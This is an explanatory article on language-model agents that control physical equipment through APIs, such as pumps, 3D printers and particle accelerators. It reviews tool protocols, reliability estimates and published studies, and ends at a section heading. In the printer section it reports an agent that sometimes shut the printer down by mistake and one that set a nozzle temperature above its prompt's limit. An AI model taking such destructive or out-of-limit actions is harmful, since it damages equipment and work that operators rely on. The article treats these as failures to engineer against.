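# Reliability of language-model agents that read and adjust physical machines through device APIs

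## How a language model reads and adjusts a machine

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, that runs in a loop. It requests actions, receives their results and decides what to do next. Most agents act on software, for example by editing code, searching the web or filling in forms, but some act on physical equipment. Many machines have an application programming interface (API), a set of functions that other programs can call to read the machine's sensors and change its settings, and an agent can call these functions too. Researchers have connected agents in this way to 3D printers, particle accelerators, microscopes, optical networks and household appliances.

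*Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents in manufacturing, describes industrial applications as still at an early stage and often reliant on predefined workflows. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) gives reasons for caution: experiments take time and money, an agent can damage valuable equipment, and a mistake in semiconductor production can travel through several processing steps before anyone detects it. An agent's reliability on such equipment depends partly on the model and partly on how engineers have described the machine to it. When a run fails, it is hard to tell from the outside whether the model reasoned badly or the description left out a unit of measurement.

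### One correction, step by step

Suppose a pump is running hot and its interface has two endpoints, which are addresses or functions that each read or change one thing. One, `read_temperature`, returns the pump's casing temperature, and the other, `set_speed`, changes the motor's speed. The operator types a request to bring the pump below 80 °C.

The model can only produce text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, passes on the task, executes the model's calls, enforces limits and keeps the log. The harness first sends the model the operator's request and a list of tools. A tool is an endpoint, or a small program around one, with a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. The tool schema specifies the arguments' types and permitted values in machine-readable form. For `set_speed`, the schema might require one number between 600 and 1,800, and the description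 would give the unit, revolutions per minute.

The model's first reply is a short piece of structured text that names `read_temperature`. The harness parses it, calls the endpoint and gets 92 °C. It adds that value to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back, because the model retains nothing between turns. On the second turn, the model requests `set_speed` with the argument 1,200. The pump accepts the command and returns a measured speed of 1,460, because the motor is still slowing down. The model requests the temperature again on the third and fourth turns and gets 92 °C, then 91 °C. On the fifth turn, it makes no request and writes that the speed is down, the temperature has begun to fall and the operator should check again in ten minutes.

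A reply without a tool call normally ends the loop, so the loop can end too early. *EAA* (Du, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for X-ray microscopy at the Advanced Photon Source, a research facility near Chicago. Its harness can require each reply to contain either a tool call or an explicit stop word, and it sends the model an automatic reminder when a reply contains neither. A harness can also cap the number of turns to prevent an endless loop. The calls, their arguments and the returned values make up the trace. An engineer who opens the pump's trace can see that the agent read the temperature before it changed the speed, and that it stopped at 91 °C, well short of the goal.

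In that trace, 1,200 is a setpoint, the value the machine has been told to reach, and 1,460 is a readback, the value the machine reports. BCDA-APS's *Coming to Bluesky from EPICS*, a guide to the control software at the Advanced Photon Source, describes a third signal that some devices have, a "done" flag that marks the end of a movement. Some temperature controllers lack this flag, so the software determines when they are done by checking whether the readback is within a tolerance of the setpoint. The guide also warns that an ordinary read returns the latest value in local memory, which a background process keeps up to date, and that getting a fresh reading from the device requires a separate option. An agent has this information only if someone includes it in the tool's description.

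The agent can set the pump's speed but not its temperature, so even a speed readback of exactly 1,200 doesn't show whether the casing is cooling.

### A common format for tools

At first, a language model's tools were tied to the application that defined them. The AI company Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to give tools a standard form (*Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). A program that offers tools is an MCP server, and an agent application that uses them is a client. Du and colleagues explain that the client doesn't need to know how a tool works internally. A laboratory can therefore write one server for its microscope and use it from several agent applications. The protocol has spread quickly. According to the project's announcement of its July 2026 version, the main development kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a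 month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The client mostly sends two messages. It uses `tools/list` to get the name, description and schema of each tool, and `tools/call` to use one. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), distinguishes two kinds of error. An unknown tool name or a malformed request produces a protocol error, which a model is less likely to be able to fix. An out-of-range value, such as a request for 12,000 revolutions per minute, produces an execution error with an explanation, which the client should pass back to the model so that it can try again. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a human be able to refuse any call.

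MCP standardizes the form of a tool, but whoever writes the tool's description defines its meaning. In one of the specification's examples, a weather tool returns a temperature of type "number", and the unit, Celsius, appears only in the free-text description. If a pump server returned Fahrenheit under a careless description, the output would pass every automatic check, and the agent would receive a casing temperature of 198 degrees without a reliable indication of the unit.

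### Reasoning between the actions

The alternating replies and results in the pump example follow a pattern called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model writes a thought, then an action, then receives an observation, and repeats. A thought, such as "92 is above the limit, a lower speed should reduce the load, try 1,200", has no effect on the outside world. It only adds to the text from which the model produces its next step.

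Yao and colleagues compared this with reasoning alone on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, and classified samples of the failures by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures when the model only reasoned, and for none when it could look things up. Reasoning errors rose from 16% of failures to 47%, including runs in which the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. This suggests that a model with a real reading from a machine in the conversation is less likely to make one up, but can still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

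Researchers dispute how much the written thoughts contribute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced the method's success in sequential tasks, such as those in the text game AlfWorld, to worked examples in the prompt that closely resembled the task, and found no benefit from interleaving thoughts with actions. This dispute concerns models that had to learn the format from a few examples. Developers now train models to use tools, and the loop has become so ordinary that *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, counted one paper about the loop itself among 584 on how agents execute their tasks. ReAct is now mostly a name for the loop's structure, and the method's 2022 results are weak evidence that a current agent can operate a pump reliably.

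### What an agent adds to a script or a controller

An engineer could handle the hot pump with one line of code that sets the speed to 1,200 if the casing exceeds 85 °C. Such a script runs in milliseconds and gives the same output for the same input, and anyone can read it in advance to see everything it will do.

For continuous correction, industry has the PID controller. It computes its output $u$ from the error $e$, the difference between the setpoint and the measured value:

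$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error accumulated so far, and the third to how fast the error is changing. With a target of 75 °C and a reading of 92 °C, the error is −17. If $K_p$ is 20 revolutions per minute per degree, the first term lowers the pump's speed by 340 revolutions per minute from its normal value, and the second keeps lowering it further for as long as the casing stays too warm. The three constants must be well chosen, but the controller doesn't need a model of the pump.

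Either of these is the better choice when an engineer foresaw the problem. But if the temperature sensor breaks and returns −40 °C, the PID controller treats the pump as extremely cold and drives it to top speed. An agent can recognize that no casing in a heated building is that cold, leave the speed alone and report a broken sensor, even though nobody wrote a rule for this. It can also accept a request such as "keep it quiet until the meeting ends, but don't let it overheat", which no controller takes as input. Du and colleagues give the same reason for using agents on X-ray instruments, where many steps depend on interpreting an image in context and so are hard to write as fixed rules.

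Using a language model makes control less predictable. The model samples its output from a probability distribution, so identical inputs can produce different replies, as Yanguas-Gil points out. Du and colleagues add that it remains uncertain whether a model will call the right tool with the right arguments, that performance tends to fall when the list of tools grows too long, and that an agent in charge of a whole workflow may do worse than the optimized routines it replaced. Their software therefore supports three arrangements. A conventional program can run the process and use the model for a single judgement, such as whether two images contain the same feature. The agent can also run the loop while fixed rules trigger certain calculations, or it can control everything. For the pump, a sensible compromise would be to have the PID controller hold the temperature and let the agent change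 only the target.

### Five questions about reliability

If the pump is still hot after the agent has finished, the fault may be in any of several places, each needing a different repair.

Finding the right endpoint is easy for an agent with two tools but harder in a plant with forty pumps, where the casing temperature may be labeled with a code such as TT-3107. Success there depends heavily on whether someone has prepared an endpoint mapping, a table or tree that links each physical quantity to the endpoint that reads or sets it.

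A harness can check mechanically whether a call was valid by comparing it with the schema, which makes validity the easiest of the five questions to measure and also the easiest to overrate. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) stress in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a valid call can be the wrong action. For example, a setting of 1,200 meant for one pump also satisfies the schema of the pump next to it.

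An agent can misdiagnose a machine from accurate readings if it combines them incorrectly. A casing temperature of 92 °C suggests too much load when the motor is running at full speed. At low speed, the same temperature may mean poor cooling, since many motors drive their own fan, and slowing such a motor further makes the overheating worse. Inaccurate readings are a separate hazard. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Obada Kraishan in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91% of trials but a plausible wrong value in only 59%.

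An agent's action must also come in time and have the intended physical effect. The effect is hard to judge when no reply arrives, because a pump may have slowed down even though its confirmation was lost. In UndoBench, a 2026 benchmark, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. Repeating "set the speed to 1,200" is harmless, but repeating "lower the speed by 300" can reduce the speed by 600.

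### Two estimates

The time an agent takes is a sum over its turns. If $m_i$ is the model's time on turn $i$, $t_i$ the time for the tool calls on that turn, and $s$ the time the machine needs to settle afterwards, the latency over $k$ turns is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{k}(m_i + t_i) + s$$

The pump run had five turns and four calls. At 3 seconds a turn and 0.1 seconds a call, it took 15.4 seconds, excluding settling time. Nearly all of that was model time, so a faster pump interface would have saved almost no time. The speed command was complete after 6.2 seconds, and the agent spent the other 9.2 checking and reporting. If the casing takes four minutes to cool, those checks came far too early to show whether the correction had worked, and an agent that didn't wait might have cut the speed again.

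Whether 15.4 seconds is slow depends on the machine. According to the documentation for EPICS, control software common at large research facilities, one reading every five seconds is adequate for the temperature of a mass of water, while a control loop whose variable changes quickly might need one every tenth of a second. The agent's run lasts about three of the five-second intervals, or 154 of the tenth-of-a-second ones. The factory cases cover how much delay a real control loop tolerates.

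The other estimate concerns the chance of getting through a task without error. If every step succeeds with probability $p$, and the steps fail independently, a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p^n$. Ten steps at 98% give $0.98^{10}$, or about 0.82. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to ask how long a chain can get before its chance of success drops to some level $s$:

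$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent has an even chance of completing a task of about 34 steps if it gets each step right 98% of the time, 69 steps at 99%, and 693 steps at 99.9%. Small gains in per-step reliability therefore make much longer tasks feasible, provided that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, and that the agent has no chance to correct a mistake.

Errors at different steps are often not independent. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a supplied list, which requires no planning, and planted errors in the record of earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on later steps. Models that reason at length before answering were largely immune, so this weakness may matter less for current systems. Whatever the model, errors can also share a cause. If a description gives the wrong unit,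 every temperature in the run will be wrong, and the next run will repeat the error. The welding-monitor case discusses this kind of repetition. *The Horizon Gap* therefore treats independent failure only as a "useful null model". In one of the benchmarks it reviews, a simulated vending business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that derailed and rarely recovered. An average success rate per step would not show this difference between runs.

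Agents are less likely to fail if they can recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented numbers, in which an agent makes an error on 3% of steps and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of causing final failure at each later step. Without recovery, the agent survives 100 steps about 10% of the time. If it has a 25% chance per step of noticing and repairing an error, it survives about 60% of the time. The study also used a language model to annotate 95 real failed runs on software tasks. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it.

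## Correcting a 3D print between layers

A 3D printer gives an agent regular chances to recover from errors because it builds a part in layers, and a camera can photograph each layer before the next covers it. The most common type, fused deposition modeling, melts a plastic filament and pushes it through a moving nozzle. It often fails; *LLM-3D Print* (Jadhav, Pak and Barati Farimani, 2024) cites studies in which 20% of prints in PLA, a common printing plastic, failed and overall failure rates reached 41.1%. The paper describes an early agent, built at Carnegie Mellon University, that examines each layer, queries the printer's settings and changes them before the next layer begins.

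### The printer and its agents

The main test machine was a Creality Ender 5 Plus, a consumer printer, with a 1 mm nozzle for which the manufacturer provides no settings. The team installed Klipper, open-source firmware that moves most of the computing from the printer's circuit board to an ordinary computer. A companion program, Moonraker, provides an API for the printer's temperature, speed, extrusion rate and fan. Changes reach the printer as G-code, the line-by-line command language of most 3D printers. Two cameras on the frame photograph the part from above and from the front.

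After each layer, the printer pauses, parks its nozzle and takes both pictures. The modules that then check the layer and adjust the printer all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. An image check compares the new pictures with the previous layer's, lists the defects and rates the layer out of ten. If it reports a problem, a supervisor module activates an information planner, which lists what to find out from the printer, and an executor gets that information through API calls. A solution planner uses the results to write a list of changes. A second executor applies them, and a third resumes the print. The executors follow the ReAct loop, so if the printer's response suggests that a command failed, they can try another endpoint or rewrite the G-code.

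The team wrote a lot of printing knowledge into the prompts, though it didn't train the model on printing. For one print, the image prompt included the information that the bed was perfectly level and that no layer had shifted sideways. The planners worked from lists of 12 and 19 ready-made questions, such as which settings could fix the failure without human help. The solution planner's prompt also set a nozzle temperature limit of 205 °C. In a test with TPU, a flexible plastic, the agent raised the nozzle to 220 °C, so either the limit was different for that material or the model didn't follow it. A harness that rejected temperatures above the limit would have removed the doubt.

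### A disturbance before layer 9

Jadhav and colleagues' most detailed example is a wrench printed in PLA. They used default settings for the first layer, then cut the extrusion rate by 25% and set the speed to 170 mm per second for the rest. They place these values within the standard range for PLA, but extruding a quarter less plastic tends to leave gaps, so the agent started with a known fault that a higher flow rate could repair.

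Before layer 9, someone blocked the vertical axis by hand, which left the nozzle at the wrong height. The team didn't use the API for this because the agent could have found the cause in the list of recent commands. Printers of this kind usually count the steps they send to their motors and don't measure where the nozzle is. The height in the API therefore probably still looked correct, and the agent had to rely on the photographs.

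At layer 9, the image check found uneven extrusion, separation between layers, and stringing (fine threads the nozzle leaves when it crosses a gap). It missed a blob of excess plastic that experts had marked. The agent then read the flow rate, the fan speed, the Z-offset (a correction to the nozzle's height), and the retraction settings, which control how far and how fast the printer pulls the filament back to stop it dripping. It raised the flow rate from 105% to 110% and the retraction speed from 50 to 55 mm per second, lengthened the retraction, and adjusted the Z-offset. At layer 10, it again detected a wrong height and kept trying to correct it.

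These changes could improve only the layers not yet printed. On a later layer, an expert noted that the separation from layer 9 had become prominent. The finished wrench still had cleaner edges and a smoother surface than one printed without the agent. The quality of that other wrench declined as the print went on.

### How good the diagnoses were

Jadhav and colleagues compared the agent's defect lists with expert labels and with the answers of 14 engineers, some of whom had little printing experience. They report that the agent agreed strongly with the experts on the main defects and raised fewer false alarms than the engineers about rare ones such as cracks.

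The layer-by-layer labels in the paper's supplement make this agreement less impressive. The agent reported an extrusion problem and stringing on all 17 annotated layers. The experts listed each of these defects on 16 of the 17, so a program that always reported both would have matched them equally well. The agent did worse on defects that were less constant. It reported warping, in which the edges of a part curl upward, on 11 layers, and the experts agreed on three. It found two of the five blobs. Jadhav and colleagues credit it with noticing layer separation at layers 7 and 11 before the experts did, but the disturbance did not come until just before layer 9, so the warning at layer 7 may have been a false alarm.

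The label "extrusion issue" also covers two opposite faults, too little plastic and too much, which call for opposite changes to the flow. The expert noted slight over-extrusion on the eighth layer and both unfilled and overfilled spots on the ninth. The agent diagnosed under-extrusion and raised the flow. Its label matched the expert's, but its correction may have made part of the layer worse.

Strength is a more direct measure of whether the corrections helped. Fabbaloo's *LLM Agents Step Into The 3D Printer Control Loop* (2026), a trade report on the journal version of the study, gives results from compression tests. A square structure printed with the agent withstood 5 times the peak load of one printed without it. The ratio was 2.5 for an auxetic structure (a lattice that gets wider when stretched), 1.6 for a hexagonal cell and 1.3 for a hemisphere. These gains are large, but they are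 relative to prints that nobody corrected. The study did not compare the agent with an experienced operator, who could have noticed the lack of plastic on the second layer and raised the flow once.

The team also made few prints. Besides the wrench, they printed raised lettering and two single-layer squares, one in PLA and one in TPU. The agent checked the squares four times within the layer, and they filled in steadily as printing went on. Jadhav and colleagues didn't test the system with the supervisor, the planners or the ready-made questions removed one at a time, so it is unclear which parts of the system the results depend on. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one might diagnose problems from the photographs better.

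### Finding the right command

The team's trouble with the printer's interface is less likely to disappear with a better model. The team first gave the agent the full firmware documentation, which exceeded GPT-4o's context limit of 128,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. As a result, the agent occasionally shut the printer down, typically after mistaking persistent errors for signs of a critical failure. A check against the tool schema would not have blocked these shutdowns, because shutdown is a valid command and the right response to a real emergency.

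The team replaced the documentation with a short list of settings that the agent could change, leaving out the commands for shutdown, restart and permanent firmware changes. The text now fitted into the context, which may have helped the model to interpret errors. The agent also could no longer issue the dangerous commands, and that restriction alone is enough to stop it from shutting down the printer, however badly it misreads an error.

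Even with the short list, finding a setting took some guesswork. In the executor's prompt, the team advises the model to "try semantically similar words" when it can't find a setting. The current print speed, for example, has no entry under that name. It is the product of a speed and a speed factor, both stored in the `gcode_move` object, and the team had to explain this in the prompt. Jadhav and colleagues report that the time for each layer depended partly on whether the model found the relevant endpoints. They proposed giving it an endpoint mapping, which they expected to make the agent faster and more reliable, but they didn't test this. Researchers working on particle accelerators later measured the effect of such mappings.

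Margadji and Pattinson (2025), in *Hybrid Reasoning for Perception, Explanation, and Autonomous Action in Manufacturing*, describe CIPHER, a printer agent from the University of Cambridge that uses an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They converted the documentation for Marlin, a common printer firmware, into a structured list with a short description of each command. The agent first reasons about the problem in words. A search program then finds the command whose description is closest in meaning and adds its usage notes to the prompt.

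Margadji and Pattinson tested this on 100 written scenarios with random combinations of temperature, speed, nozzle height and material. They had a language model compare the answers in pairs and used the results to calculate Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. With the command list and explicit function calls, CIPHER scored 1,238, close to GPT-4o at 1,241 and ahead of the smaller GPT-4o mini at 1,218. Its 20-point lead over GPT-4o mini corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. The command list seems to have helped CIPHER catch up with the much larger GPT-4o, but the list and the function calls were added together, so the test can't separate their effects. The judge also rated written answers, not printed parts.

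A somewhat better comparison exists for reading a printer than for adjusting it. Karuka and Nguyen (2026), in *In-process large language model requesting through knowledge graphs*, connected language models to a digital twin (a live software copy) of a Prusa i3 MK3S+ printer during 50 prints. They tried three ways of supplying the data. The first was a knowledge graph, a structured network that links the printer to its current job, its live state and one-minute summaries of its measurements. The second searched for relevant summaries by similarity of meaning, and the third passed the model raw data from the printer. The graph generally did best on five questions, which ranged from the current print status to whether the part had failed. However, the raw-data version received only the first five minutes of measurements, so structure wasn't the only difference between the methods. The agent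 could move only the simulated printer, so the study doesn't show whether better answers lead to better corrections.

Printer manufacturers could do more of this work themselves. Fabbaloo's Kerry Stevenson wonders whether agents like this one will remain laboratory demonstrations until printers come with safer, more structured control interfaces.

### What the pause costs

The agent took 15 to 45 seconds per layer, which adds 25 to 75 minutes to a 100-layer print. Jadhav and colleagues suggest checking only every few layers, which would save time but let a fault spread further before the agent sees it. The agent can't simply work while the printer runs, because at 170 mm per second the nozzle would lay about five meters of plastic during a 30-second analysis.

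Stopping the printer also damaged the part. A hot nozzle oozes while it waits, and the repeated trips to the parking position caused stringing. The team added a 20 mm wide cylinder beside the wrench, where the nozzle could shed the oozed plastic and refill before returning to the part. The agent also adjusted the retraction settings, which reduced the stringing but did not eliminate it. Jadhav and colleagues also attribute the stringing to high flow, low speed and high temperature. The agent usually corrected gaps by increasing flow and reducing speed, so these corrections may have worsened the stringing that its delay had caused.

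Before anyone connected a language model to a printer, Brion and Pattinson (2022) warned in *Generalisable 3D printing error detection and correction via multi-head neural networks* that pausing to photograph a layer slows production and can cause errors through uneven extrusion. Their system, CAXTON, uses an inexpensive webcam aimed at the nozzle and corrects the print while it is running. To train it, they ran eight printers with randomly chosen settings and took a picture every 0.4 seconds, collecting about 1.2 million pictures of 192 parts. Software chose the settings, so it could label every picture automatically. From a single image, the resulting neural network classifies the flow, speed, nozzle height and temperature each as too low, good or too high.

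CAXTON also splits long nozzle movements into pieces of at most 2.5 mm, so that a new setting takes effect quickly. But a large change can still take up to about six seconds to show in the pictures, because the plastic and the heater need time to respond. A controller that reacts within a second or two therefore works almost as well as a faster one.

Other trained systems show similar speed. *An Efficient and Uncertainty-aware Reinforcement Learning Framework for Quality Assurance* (2025)

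 describes a controller that learned by trial and error in a simulated printer. On a real one, this framework recovered from a flow of 300% and from one of 30%, with a single overshoot to 130% in the second case. For printed hydrogels, the soft materials used in tissue engineering, the review *Artificial Intelligence Informed Hydrogel Biomaterials in Additive Manufacturing* reports that vision models detected extrusion faults with about 90% accuracy in under 0.1 seconds per frame. Feedback from such models reduced the variance in strand width by about 30%.

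Trained models are this fast but cover a narrow range of faults. CAXTON works on printers and materials that were not in its training data, but it evaluates only four settings. It has no output for a wrong retraction length, and an operator cannot tell it in words that the filament is damp. The language-model agent covers a wider range of faults and needs no training images, but it takes many seconds per decision and its diagnoses are less dependable.

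CIPHER combines the two approaches. A small vision network estimates the flow from a picture of the nozzle and passes its estimate to the language model, which generates an explanation of the situation and the command. Margadji and Pattinson trained versions with and without this network and tested them on 1,000 new pictures. The network cut the average error in estimated flow from 83 percentage points to about 18. Longer training without the network didn't help. For one picture taken at a flow of 300%, the version without the network gave 100% and good extrusion, while the version with it gave 270% and over-extrusion.

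The language model was much better at the next step, which was to calculate a correction and write the G-code command. Given 100 pairs of estimated and reported flow values, it added only about 0.2 points to the error, so nearly all the inaccuracy in this task came from reading the picture. The average error of 18 points is considerable, since the study counts a flow between 90% and 110% as good.

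CIPHER takes about 2.3 seconds to respond, with 1.5 spent estimating the flow and 0.8 producing a correction. A change can take six seconds to become visible, so a hybrid of this kind could plausibly work without a pause. Margadji and Pattinson acknowledge that conventional controllers respond faster still, and that an agent that only imitates them may be unnecessary. They see CIPHER's advantage in cases that a fixed set of corrections doesn't cover. In the written scenarios, CIPHER slowed the feed for a flexible filament that might buckle, and once recommended abandoning a print whose faults it classed as beyond repair.

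No one has published the share of failing prints that Cambridge's or Carnegie Mellon's agent saves, so it is hard to say how either would perform in a workshop with dozens of printers.

### Advice before and between prints

Much of the 2026 work on printing agents avoids the time pressure by using the model before a print starts or after it ends. *3D Printing of Continuous-Fiber-Reinforced Composites*, a review, classifies a system as closed-loop control only if it measures the process as it happens, diagnoses the fault, generates a correction and demonstrably carries it out. It classifies a system that recommends settings from past data or simulations as decision support.

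Decision support lets ordinary software check the model's suggestions before printing starts. In *Programming Manufacturing Robots with Imperfect AI* (2026), a language model proposes print settings, and a separate program scores them by analyzing the nozzle's planned path. The model receives the score and a list of detected problems, then tries again. This method found the best settings of those compared for 78% of the test objects, and none of its choices fell into the "likely to fail" category. The scoring program only approximates a real print, so these figures depend on how well it predicts failure.

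*LLM-ADAM* (2026) similarly divides the work of checking G-code for defects before printing. It argues against having one model read a long machine program, find the relevant values, know the safe ranges, compare the numbers and decide which deviations matter. Instead, it splits these jobs into stages and passes the results between them in a fixed format that ordinary software produces.

For metal printing, *AgentAM* (2026) describes an adviser that runs on Claude Opus 4.5 and gets its numbers from predictive models of the melting process. If one of these models fails to load or run, the tool returns an error and no value. This is sensible because agents notice explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong numbers, but it doesn't help when a model runs normally and gives a bad prediction.

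The Carnegie Mellon group has also used an agent to adjust settings between builds rather than between layers. In *AI Agentic Selective Laser Sintering Process Optimization*, Pak, Alvarado and Barati Farimani (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Fable to choose settings for a printer that fuses nylon powder with a laser. The printer's API had little documentation, so the agent communicated with it mainly through custom firmware plugins. MCP tools gave the agent data on materials, earlier builds and strength tests, and let it set the parameters of the next build. The user could see the proposed settings and the model's explanation for them before each build.

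The table shows the builds in two materials, a nylon 11 powder and a blend of two nylon 12 powders. Stiffness is the tensile modulus of the best sample in each build.

| Build | Powder | Laser energy (mJ/mm) | Overlap (%) | Surface temperature (°C) | Stiffness (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | Nylon 11 | 36 | 50 | 186 | 934 |
| P | Nylon 11 | 32 | 33 | 186 | 827 |
| Q | Nylon 11 | 32 | 50 | 186 | 1,323 |
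| R | Nylon 11 | 34 | 50 | 188 | 1,571 |
| S | Nylon 12 blend | 48 | 50 | 168 | 1,092 |
| T | Nylon 12 blend | 56 | 50 | 168 | 1,675 |
| U | Nylon 12 blend | 56 | 50 | 172 | 1,678 |

The nylon 11 parts came close to the manufacturer's stiffness figure of 1,680 MPa within four builds, though the second build was worse than the first. For the blend, the last change barely affected stiffness but raised the breaking strength from 35.2 to 44.4 MPa. Pak and colleagues had earlier tuned a third powder by hand over about 15 builds. That number can't be fairly compared with the agent's three or four, because the team was still calibrating the machine and the agent could use the data from those builds. Judging each build by its best sample also overstates its quality, since parts from one side of the powder bed were consistently stiffer than those from the other, probably because of uneven heating.

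The model's 45-second analysis adds almost nothing to the total time, because a finished build often cools for more than eight hours before anyone can remove and test the parts. But a poor choice of settings can waste a whole day. Build O warped so badly during printing that the team recovered only three samples to test.

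## Finding the right control channel in a particle accelerator

An agent can hardly work on a particle accelerator without an endpoint mapping, which Jadhav and colleagues proposed for their printer but did not test. The Advanced Light Source (ALS) at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California keeps electrons circulating in a ring and supplies the X-rays they emit to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control system has more than 230,000 channels (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility*). A channel, also called a process variable, is a named signal that programs can read and sometimes write. A command to the wrong channel can cause the beam to be lost, which typically stops the experiments for at least 30 minutes and sometimes for hours.

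Channel names are hard to guess. *Evaluating In-Context Learning for Advanced Light Source EPICS Process Variable Prediction* (Wu, De Chant and colleagues) gives the example of an operator who asks for the readback of the second "SHD" in sector 4, which is on channel `SR04C___SHD2___AM00`. An outsider might work out the sector and the device from this name, but not that `AM00` marks the readback. Other parts of the machine follow other conventions because the control system has grown over 40 years.

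In *From Natural Language to Control Signals*, Hellert, Agladze and colleagues (2025) use the term "semantic channel finding" for translating ordinary words into channel names. They describe four kinds of mapping for it, with prototypes at working accelerators.

### Why the whole list does not fit in a prompt

The simplest mapping is a list of every channel with a short description, which the harness includes in the prompt. Osprey, an open-source framework from Berkeley Lab for connecting agents to control systems, can build such lists. One entry in its tutorial, Osprey's *Part 2*, pairs the name `AcceleratingTubeGradingResistorDiagnosticCurrent` with a nine-word description. An entry like this takes roughly 25 tokens, which gives the following totals for 300 channels and for the whole ALS:

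$$300 \times 25 = 7{,}500 \qquad\qquad 230{,}000 \times 25 = 5{,}750{,}000$$

The short list would fill about 6% of the 128,000-token context that the printer agent's GPT-4o had. The long list is about 45 times the size of that context, and even a model that accepts a million tokens could hold only 40,000 of its entries. Osprey can cut a list into pieces of 50 channels and search each piece separately. At the ALS, one question would then take 4,600 model calls, and the model could not compare a candidate in one piece with a better one in another. Somebody would also have to write the missing descriptions first.

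### A dictionary for a small machine

The free-electron laser at the University of California, Santa Barbara, has about 300 channels, so the full list fits in the model's prompt. The original addresses are terse, such as `TMVST` for the terminal voltage setpoint. The team gave each channel a second, readable name, such as `TerminalVoltageSetPoint`, and had a language model generate many of these names from the existing descriptions. During a search, the model receives only the readable names and the descriptions, and ordinary software then looks up the address.

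To search for a channel, the model first splits a request such as "grading resistor currents and terminal voltage" into two. It then reads the whole dictionary and picks the matching entries, with instructions that favor leaving out a doubtful channel over including a wrong one. Finally, software checks that every name the model picked is in the database. If one isn't, the model gets up to two chances to correct or remove it.

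Hellert and colleagues tested this on 30 requests written by experts, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model. It returned exactly the right set of channels more than 90% of the time and took 2 to 3 seconds per request. In a sample run in the Osprey tutorial, 27 requests were fully correct, two were partly correct and one failed. The run also has a perfect consistency score, but the sample configuration uses each question only once, so the score can't show whether the answers would vary with repetition.

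The study recommends this method for up to about 1,000 channels. The tutorial recommends putting the whole list in one prompt only when there are fewer than 200 channels, although its own example lists 255. Operators of larger machines can still use the method by listing only a few hundred important channels.

### Down a tree, one choice at a time

If a facility's channels have a regular hierarchy, the model can find one without seeing the full list. At each level, the harness offers only the options that exist there and accepts nothing else. The tutorial works through the request "What's the beam current?" on an example accelerator with 1,050 channels:

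| Level | Options | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| System | Magnets, vacuum, radio frequency, diagnostics | Diagnostics |
| Family | Current transformer (DCCT), beam position, emittance, tune | DCCT |
| Device | MAIN | MAIN |
| Field | Current, status | Current |
| Subfield | Setpoint (SP), readback (RB) | RB |

Software assembles the choices into the channel name `DIAG:DCCT[MAIN]:CURRENT:RB` and checks that it exists. The model chose the readback because the user asked for a measured value. It shouldn't have had to choose, since nobody can set the beam current through the sensor that measures it. The sample database elsewhere in the tutorial lists only a readback for this sensor, so a tree built from that database would not offer the wrong option.

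A magnet has both a setpoint channel, which holds the commanded current, and a readback channel, which holds the measured current. Suppose an operator asks for the current in the third focusing magnet, whose power supply has failed. The setpoint may still be 120 amperes while the readback is zero. An agent that reads the setpoint will report a healthy magnet, and nothing in the reply will look wrong. Trying to set the current through the readback channel is an easier mistake to catch, because that channel is read-only and the attempt should produce an error. The description of each channel therefore has to make clear whether it is a command or a measurement.

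Cosylab, a company that builds control systems, used this method for an accelerator under commissioning. Its test system had 1,230 channels in a tree of six levels, 72% of them in the vacuum system. A search takes four to six model calls, depending on the depth of the tree rather than the number of channels. With eight options at each of six levels, a tree can hold 262,144 channels, more than the ALS has, and the model reads at most 48 options to reach any one of them. Requests that match several branches take more calls because the agent must follow each branch separately.

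Hellert and colleagues give no accuracy figure for the Cosylab system. For the tutorial's example database, the reported score is perfect on 47 requests, at an average of 5.6 seconds each. But Osprey's developers caution against tests of this kind. They say a channel finder commonly scores over 95% on requests written by its developers and below 60% once operators start using it, because developers phrase requests in the terms of the database they built. They advise collecting requests from at least three to five operators, physicists or engineers.

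### Searching systematic names

The European XFEL, a 3 km long X-ray laser near Hamburg, has no prepared tree, but its names follow a pattern. At DESY, the German research center where the prototype was built, each address consists of a facility, a device, a location and a property. `XFEL.DIAG` is the XFEL's diagnostic equipment, `CAMERA` is a type of device, and `IMAGE` is a property with a short description.

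The agent is a ReAct loop that runs on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It has tools to list facilities, devices, locations and properties. Another tool assembles the address and checks it against the control system. If the address is invalid, the agent goes back and reconsiders. To save time, the agent can also guess likely terms and give them to a fuzzy search program, which returns the five closest real addresses. The agent accepts one if it fits the request. If none fits, it goes through the lists.

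The agent found the right address for 58 of 60 expert requests, in an average of 8 ± 4 exchanges with its tools. This method needs less preparation than a tree because the names already contain the structure, but it therefore depends on decades of consistent naming. Hellert and colleagues judged that it would not work on the ALS's raw names.

### Asking by meaning

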